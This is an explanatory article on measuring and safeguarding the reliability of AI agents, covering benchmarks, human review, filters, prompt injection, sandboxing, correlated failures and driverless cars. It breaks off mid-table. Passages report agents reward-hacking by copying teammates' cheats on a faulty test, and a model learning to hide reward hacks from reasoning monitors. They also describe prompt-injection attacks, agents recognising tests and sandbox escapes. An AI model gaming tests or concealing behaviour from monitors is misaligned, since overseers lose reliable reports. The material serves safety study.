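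A system that can recognise tests is a harder problem, and Dalrymple and colleagues gave this as a reason not to rely on testing. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the task is real, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real tasks is again 3%. But the developers don't know the 99% figure, and if the agent recognises every test, more tests won't help. Drawing tests from real tasks makes them harder to recognise, and monitoring the agent in use avoids the problem if the agent can't detect the monitoring.

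### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Developers can use it to combine tests with proofs, design limits and experience. Some standards instead prescribe good engineering practices. Littlewood and Strigini object that these practices do not guarantee extreme reliability, and that nobody has collected much evidence of how well they work. They want each claim to come with a stated level of confidence.

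An agent that repairs servers might have a rollback system that can undo its changes. If the agent completes 10,000 tasks without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.03%. If the developers then deliberately cause 300 failures and the rollback system reverses all of them, it probably misses fewer than 1%. Multiplying these two bounds gives at most 3 lasting failures per million tasks. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the combined bound has at least 90%. Testing the whole system on random tasks would take about a million tasks without a lasting failure to reach the same figure.

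This is a strong argument for testing containment separately, but it holds only if the deliberate failures resemble the ones that will happen in use. For example, the 300 trials might not include a common-cause failure, in which one fault damages both the server and its backups. A good safety case states the assumption that the test failures resemble real ones, so that critics can challenge it.

The safety case also needs an expiry rule. Pan and colleagues say that the evidence may lapse whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it searches change, and that developers should retest whatever the change affects. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires reliability tests to use the same software version as the claim. If a company takes three months to gather its evidence and its supplier replaces the model every two months, the case will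 expire before the company finishes it. Evidence about a rollback system or a permission limit that operates outside the model may stay valid longer, although a new model can also fail in ways that the old safeguards have never had to handle.

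## Laboratory measurements of agent reliability

Laboratory tests of AI agents are usually far too small to put a useful upper limit on how often rare failures occur. Most give an agent each task once and report its *accuracy*, the share of tasks it completes. Pan and colleagues object that average accuracy measures what a system can do, not how dependably it does it.

Suppose two agents each have 60% accuracy. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 40, while the other has a 60% chance of completing each task. Once a company knows which tasks the first agent can do, it can use the agent only for those. It can't do this with the second agent, which might fail any task.

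### One success in k runs, or k in a row

Running each task several times distinguishes the two agents. Researchers write *pass@k* for the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* runs of a task, and *pass^k* for the probability that it succeeds in all *k*. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

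An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight runs, but it will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time. One success is enough for a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, but an airline whose agent handles eight identical refund requests needs all eight to succeed.

If an agent's accuracy averages 90% over many tasks, its pass^8, the chance that it completes the same task in all eight attempts, is at least 43%. If it always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The further pass^k falls below accuracy, the more the agent's failures are spread across tasks it sometimes completes.

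The measure comes from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a fictional shop or airline. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, a second language model plays the customer from a hidden script, and the agent must follow a written policy. The benchmark grades only the final state of the database, so an agent that skipped an identity check could still pass.

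Future AGI's *Tau-bench explained* cites a result in which an agent completed 69.2% of tasks in a single run and 46.2% in all four runs. If every task had been equally difficult and every run independent, the agent would have completed 23% of tasks in all four runs. Some failures were therefore concentrated in hard tasks, and the rest were due to chance.

Newer models still don't complete tasks reliably. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, by the data company Toloka, reports a test of 18 models on routine office tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 52% of the tasks in all five runs. Its score rose only to about 60% under the most generous scoring method, so most of its failures on the test were probably not due to chance.

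### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest of these measurements. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. From the airline part of tau-bench, they kept only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest, such as answer keys that required cancellations the airline's policy forbade. Removing the flawed tasks raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 52.8% to 71.8%, according to Princeton's page on Google's models.

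Rabanser and colleagues planned five runs of every task under identical conditions. They then changed one thing at a time:

- GPT-4o reworded each task in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users.
- A program made the agent's tools fail, with a probability of 0.2 per call, by returning timeouts, server errors or garbled data.
- Another program changed the format of the data, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

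After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records of the runs for rule violations.

### What the scores mean

*Consistency* has three parts. The most important, outcome consistency, measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If *p* is the share of runs in which it completes a task, the score for that task is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time also scores 0.64, because failing regularly counts as consistent. The other two parts measure whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. (An early version of the paper gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, owing to a mistake in the formula, so outcome-consistency figures quoted from it are too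 low.)

The researchers define *robustness* as an agent's accuracy after a change divided by its accuracy before, with a maximum of 1. When GAIA questions were reworded, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 47% to about 32%, giving it a robustness score of 0.69.

*Predictability* combines calibration with discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The combined score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. At 90% confidence, the squared gap is 0.01 if the agent is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

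This combined score partly rewards accuracy. GPT-5.5 completes 79.5% of the tau-bench tasks and scores 0.844. If it had stated 79.5% confidence on every task, it would have scored 0.837 without showing users which tasks had failed.

*Safety* is 1 minus the risk of violations, where risk is their frequency times their average severity. The overall reliability score is the average of the other three dimensions.

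### Reliability over 24 months

The figures below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard, including its pages on GAIA and on the tau-bench results of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, is the oldest in the study. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026.

| | Haiku, tau-bench | GPT-5.2, tau-bench | GPT-5.5, tau-bench | Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
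|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Tasks without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
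| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rises from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model, while reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.85.

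Part of that contrast comes from the scales. Weak agents start with high reliability scores because they fail consistently. On GAIA, one agent with 25.7% accuracy has the same reliability score, 0.82, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 76.2% accuracy. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the error rate fell by about three-quarters, and the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 fell by about half. Reliability still lagged, but calling its improvement "small" seems to understate it.

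Outcome consistency improved least. GPT-5.5 is almost twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 on GAIA but hardly more consistent. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

The consistency scores on tau-bench are based on very few tasks. Although the paper specifies five runs per task, the three models' accuracy figures all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 78, which fits three runs of 26 tasks. If so, the scores imply that Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. A difference of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance.

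### Better calibration, but not always better warnings

Calibration improved much more clearly. Early models were badly overconfident, but the stated confidence of recent models, especially Anthropic's, is much closer to their actual success rates.

Discrimination improved on tau-bench but fell on GAIA, from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer model is right far more often, but its confidence is a much poorer guide to which answers need checking. A company that sent only low-confidence answers to a person for review would miss many of the failures.

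### Fewer violations, mostly about money

On tau-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of tasks, while the two newer models in the table did so in 5% or 6%. The rules include checking a customer's identity, making only authorised changes and resisting customers who try to talk the agent out of the policy. The most common violation across all the models was a financial error, such as refunding the wrong amount.

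Most violations were of low or moderate severity. But if each model had only 78 runs, a severe violation that happened in 1% of conversations would have a 46% chance of never appearing in a given model's runs. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ by only one run on this measure.

The violation counts also depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, an older model than most of those it assessed. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge has its own reliability problems and want humans to validate the results.

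### Rewording and broken tools

Agents handled most technical faults well but remained sensitive to how people worded a request. On GAIA, rewording lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.5 by 9% and that of Gemini 3.5 Flash by 12%, relative to their original scores. The effect was smaller on tau-bench, probably because an airline agent has only a few valid actions. A slight misreading of an open-ended question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

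Some rewordings also changed how hard the task was. One published example is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, so the agent only has to find the population. The robustness scores therefore reflect both sensitivity to wording and changes in difficulty.

The fault test was milder than its failure probability of 0.2 suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the testing program retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls end in a fault the agent has to handle. Even with so few faults, GPT-5.2 lost 38% of its accuracy on GAIA. Because the test is mild, high scores on it are weak evidence that an agent could cope with a long outage.

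### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how the length of task an agent can handle depends on the required success rate. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

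GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. OpenAI's earlier o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the task length by a factor of about five for both models.

If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curve's shape is also in doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within that range, so a small change in its success rate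 could change the horizon a lot.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^k on those tasks would therefore settle near one-third as *k* grew, and its pass@k near two-thirds.

Newer models have become too capable for these tests. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were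 still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations, but found none of the designs useful.

### Whether capability will bring reliability

Separate work on reliability might be unnecessary if agents keep getting more capable. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. METR's results give this view some support, since time horizons at 50% and 80% success have followed very similar trends, and METR expects the same at higher success rates.

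Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only when accuracy is nearly perfect, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Researchers also keep designing harder tests as agents improve. Below that level, similarly accurate agents can behave very differently. On GAIA, for example, an agent with 34.4% accuracy lost no accuracy when its tools failed, while the accuracy of GPT-5.2, initially 33.2%, fell by more than a third.

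Only near-perfect average accuracy guarantees that an agent is consistent. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. At 99%, it must be at least 0.96. More capable agents will therefore be consistent on any fixed set of tasks they nearly master, but people will probably also give them longer and harder tasks, on which they will again succeed only some of the time.

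The objection is weaker for the other dimensions. An agent with 99% accuracy on a benchmark could still fail when a user words a request differently. Its remaining errors on the benchmark could also range from wrong seat numbers to deleted databases, because high accuracy limits the number of errors but not their severity.

### How far the results extend

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do. For each benchmark they used only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and a different scaffold could change the scores. They also turned off random sampling wherever a model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

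An audit of the GAIA scaffold found that some agents went straight to websites that host the answers, and that a file the agents could access contained the correct answer. The researchers blocked access to these answers for the final version and fixed a fault that had made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. Before these fixes, some successes and failures did not reflect the models' abilities.

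Developers have released stronger models since the study, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had completed before, but it occasionally misread detailed instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to pursue.

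## Experiments on safeguards: human review, filters, redundancy and restricted access

Even the strongest agents misread instructions and fail some tasks, so companies add safeguards. A safeguard can miss a failure, or raise a false alarm and stop something harmless. It also takes money or time, or makes the system less useful. A low miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate and a measure of these drawbacks.

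### People who approve what an AI proposes

In human review, a system shows its answer or planned action to a person, who can accept, change or reject it. This helps only if the person notices the system's errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time.

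*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but the combination did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding the AI improved results when the person was the better of the two, but adding the person made results worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good answers as well as bad ones.

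This is a reason not to assume that a human check always adds safety, but it doesn't show that human checks are useless. The experiments mostly measured average performance, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but stops one disastrous payment a year could still be worth having.

Agents make review harder because they request permission so often. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent approve 93% of permission requests, and it worried that people stop paying attention. The approval rate can't show whether they do, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A company could find out by planting harmful requests among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers reject.

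Many users stop reviewing individual actions. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. This is reasonable for edits that a programmer can undo, but stepping in can't reverse an email that has already been sent.

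In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model handles approvals and blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With only 52 overstepping cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic recommends the mode over running an agent with no checks, but not as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

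Careful review takes a lot of time, though. If an agent makes 10,000 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the company needs about 83 hours of reviewers' time every day.

### Filters on what goes in and comes out

A filter is usually a smaller model that reads the user's message, the main model's answer or both, and scores the text. The system blocks text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

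Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested such filters at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using 10,000 generated attempts to get dangerous information out of a model. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs one-fortieth of the computation of the company's baseline filter.

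These are good results, but because misuse is rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate matters. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 0.05% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the blocked conversations would be harmful. That may be acceptable if a block causes only a moment's annoyance, but not if the company closes the account of everyone it blocks.

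The miss rate is also an average over one set of attempts, while real attackers keep trying. 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a test by the security company Gray Swan of how often instructions hidden in the material an agent reads misdirect it. The attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 8.5% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts against Argon, and a better than even chance in ten attempts against Astra.

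### Why hidden instructions may never be fully stopped

A recruiter might ask a language model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Security specialists call this problem *prompt injection*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C explains why he doubts that anyone will fully fix it.

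The title refers to an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers solved that problem with *parameterised queries*, which send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot run that text as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the CV as data or training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, but neither method guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the CV. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the phrases.

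This argument is based on how current models work, so it does not prove that no future design could keep the two apart. David C says only that his conclusion has a good chance of being true. He still advises designers to assume that someone will eventually misdirect the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. If the remaining risk is intolerable, he suggests not using a language model for the job.

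### Limiting what an agent can reach

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. David C relays a simple version of the rule, in which an agent that reads something from an outside party drops to that party's level of access. No company would let a stranger who emails it operate its payment system, so an agent reading that email shouldn't be able to operate the payment system either.

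Limits on an agent have to be enforced outside the model, by ordinary software, so that the agent cannot waive them. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. Delegation can weaken these restrictions. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed work down a hierarchy, and violations of authorisation became more common as the chain grew longer, even where the agents completed more of the work.

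*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which David C mentions as an early design of this kind, and measures its drawbacks. CaMeL splits the job between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads emails and documents but has no tools. Conventional software runs this program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a policy, such as sending a private file to an address taken from a stranger's message.

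On a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It also used nearly three times as much text, which raises the price of each task. The loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee that holds even when the attacker completely misleads the second model. The guarantee covers only actions, so a malicious document could still make the system give its user a false summary.

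*Isolation* goes further by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can reach only a few chosen folders and network addresses. This can also make human review less tiresome, because actions inside the sandbox need no approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure how often a sandbox contains a capable agent that is trying to escape, and agents have defeated such barriers in several security evaluations.

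Someone also has to notice when a barrier fails. David C recommends logging the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Failed calls are especially useful because attackers usually need several tries, and the early ones may give warning. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities.

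### Undoing the damage

Making actions reversible reduces the severity of failures but doesn't prevent them. An agent can move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it, or schedule a payment to go through in an hour unless someone cancels it. *Rollback* restores a whole system to an earlier state.

Pan and colleagues mention *Transactional No-Regression*, a rule that Chen and colleagues (2025) developed in *STRATUS* for agents that repair cloud services. The agent makes its changes in batches. After each batch, the software checks the health of the service and undoes the batch if the service is worse than before. The agent can then try another repair from a known starting point. On two benchmarks, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. This comparison is between whole systems, so the undo rule may account for only part of the gain. The comparison also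 does not measure how often an undo fails.

Rollback depends on noticing the problem in time. If an agent corrupts a customer database and nobody notices for 30 days, a company that keeps backups for 14 days has no clean copy left. Rollback also can't undo some harms, such as a leak of medical records.

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new system to a few users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day and an update introduces a serious failure in one task out of 10,000. With a full release, users would suffer about 300 failures in three days. If only 1% of tasks went to the new version, they would suffer about three, and the company would have a 95% chance of having at least one to notice. The company would probably not see a failure that happens once in a million tasks during this first stage.

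The first users of a model may also differ from later ones. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for everyone. The early stage gave defenders time to find and fix weaknesses, and Google said the model had found a critical one in software used by hospitals worldwide. But users vetted for good intentions can't show a company how the public will misuse its model.

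### When two checkers miss the same things

Redundancy helps less when safeguards share causes of failure. If two checkers each miss 1 failure in 100 independently, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. If the second checker misses half of what the first one misses, both will miss 1 in 200, fifty times as many. Each checker tested separately would miss 1 in 100 in either case, so engineers have to test the two on the same failures.

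In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a version of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake in handling difficult geometry.

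In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Of the million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent or the programming language did not eliminate the shared failures. Many of them came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which was the same for every program.

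They then grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three on 131, so voting cut failures by about two-thirds. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs, but their failures were correlated.

The groups also varied widely, with 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failing. Given the average, the others must have failed on about 416 inputs each, more than the average single program. A company that can test many combinations could pick a good one, but it would need a reliable way to recognise right answers, and it could use the same tests to improve a single program.

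### Shared mistakes between language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become harder for another model to catch.

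When one model grades another, a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark a wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues tested several judges and found that each overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those made by the same company.

Correlation also weakens a form of redundancy that job applicants rely on, the chance to try another employer. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were errors, but an applicant underrated by one model can't rely on another model to rate them correctly.

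In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) varied the models used in 18,000 test missions. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another, and a program scored both. When both agents used the same small model from the company Mistral, they both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, but choosing one from another company did not weaken it further. The Mistral model failed more than a third of the time, and stronger agents' failures might overlap to a different degree.

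One popular remedy is to have several agents answer and call in a person when they disagree, but this misses cases where they agree on a wrong answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an experiment with three machine-learning systems, on data about network intrusions and hospital readmissions, in which 57% of the errors occurred when the systems agreed.

Using a different kind of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built specifically for judging. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one of the cheaper models made with confidence, and passing the cases that model was unsure about to a language model improved results little. The study could not determine whether the shared errors came from similar training, unclear instructions or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the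 correct answers.

*More Agents, More Reliable* (2026) points out that a system of three agents and a vote can never be more reliable than the software that counts the vote. Suppose each agent fails on 1% of tasks, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that affects all three. These shared failures occur on 1 task in 1,000. Independent failures affect a majority of the agents on only about 1 task in 4,000, so adding agents would reduce only the smaller source of failure. A vote counter that fails on 1 task in 500 would cause more failures than both sources combined.

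### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

In these experiments, agents failed together because they had similar weaknesses. Agents that can read each other's work can also pass failures on. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could report the faulty test, or submit correct code and fail it.

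When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating rates differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

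Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and rejected cheats. It approved only 1 cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. One likely reason is that the record gave them a working method as well as the verdict. Where a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

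Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already recorded as accepted. Repeating the message also helped. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three further rounds, while it reached 30% when those agents stayed silent.

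These results favour removing rejected work from the shared record over merely labelling it. In large teams with an empty record, only 2 of 314 agents cheated. Starting afresh also seems to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, though the new agent lacks any useful knowledge the notes left out.

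In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem contained a test that code could not pass without cheating. Real teams of agents will encounter such tests less often, so the percentages don't apply to them. The comparison between labels is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how common faulty tests are.

### A penalty that hid what it was meant to stop

Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in this reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) illustrates why with a small training run that accidentally penalised the model whenever its reasoning mentioned a forbidden shortcut. Google reported the run in October 2026.

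Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Over the same period, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone watching only the reasoning would have missed this and thought that the penalty was working.

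If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there would be 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. A monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning would miss 112 at the start and about 459 at the end, roughly four times as many.

In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning it. The evidence comes from one small run that Google did not use for any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. A developer who keeps the reasoning out of training still needs a second check on the finished work, because the model already failed to mention one hack in nine when training began.

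## Driverless cars: failure rates and fallbacks on public roads

Driverless taxis use many of these safeguards together on public roads. Cars run by Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, have driven enough miles for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. They have had a low rate of injury crashes, but several faults have affected thousands of cars at once.

### From permit to recall

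A driverless car may operate only within its *operational design domain*, the areas, types of road and conditions that its permit covers. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves this domain. A company that carries passengers must also get its passenger safety plan approved by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Waymo requested this approval in *Advice Letter 0004*, after the DMV had approved San Diego, Sacramento and other areas in November 2025. CPUC staff issued their decision on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval (CPUC, 2026).

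Inside the domain, the car relies on duplicate equipment. Waymo's cars have cameras, lidar and radar, and backup braking and steering. If a car can't continue safely, it performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as pulling over or stopping in its lane. This resembles the switch to a simple controller in runtime assurance, but the safest place to stop depends on the traffic. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but can be dangerous on a freeway.

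The car can also send a request for help to a person. Waymo describes this *remote assistance* as a way for the car to get information about an unusual scene while its software keeps driving.

In April 2026, California adopted another safeguard, a rule that lets emergency officials order a company to keep its cars out of an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The company must answer officials' calls within 30 seconds and direct its cars away within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

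When a fault affects the whole fleet, the company can restrict where its cars drive or send them new software. If the fault is a safety defect, the company must also file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Cars recalled for a fault in their driving software rarely have to go to a garage, because they can download the fix.

| Safeguard | Who decides |
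|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The company proposes it and the DMV approves it |
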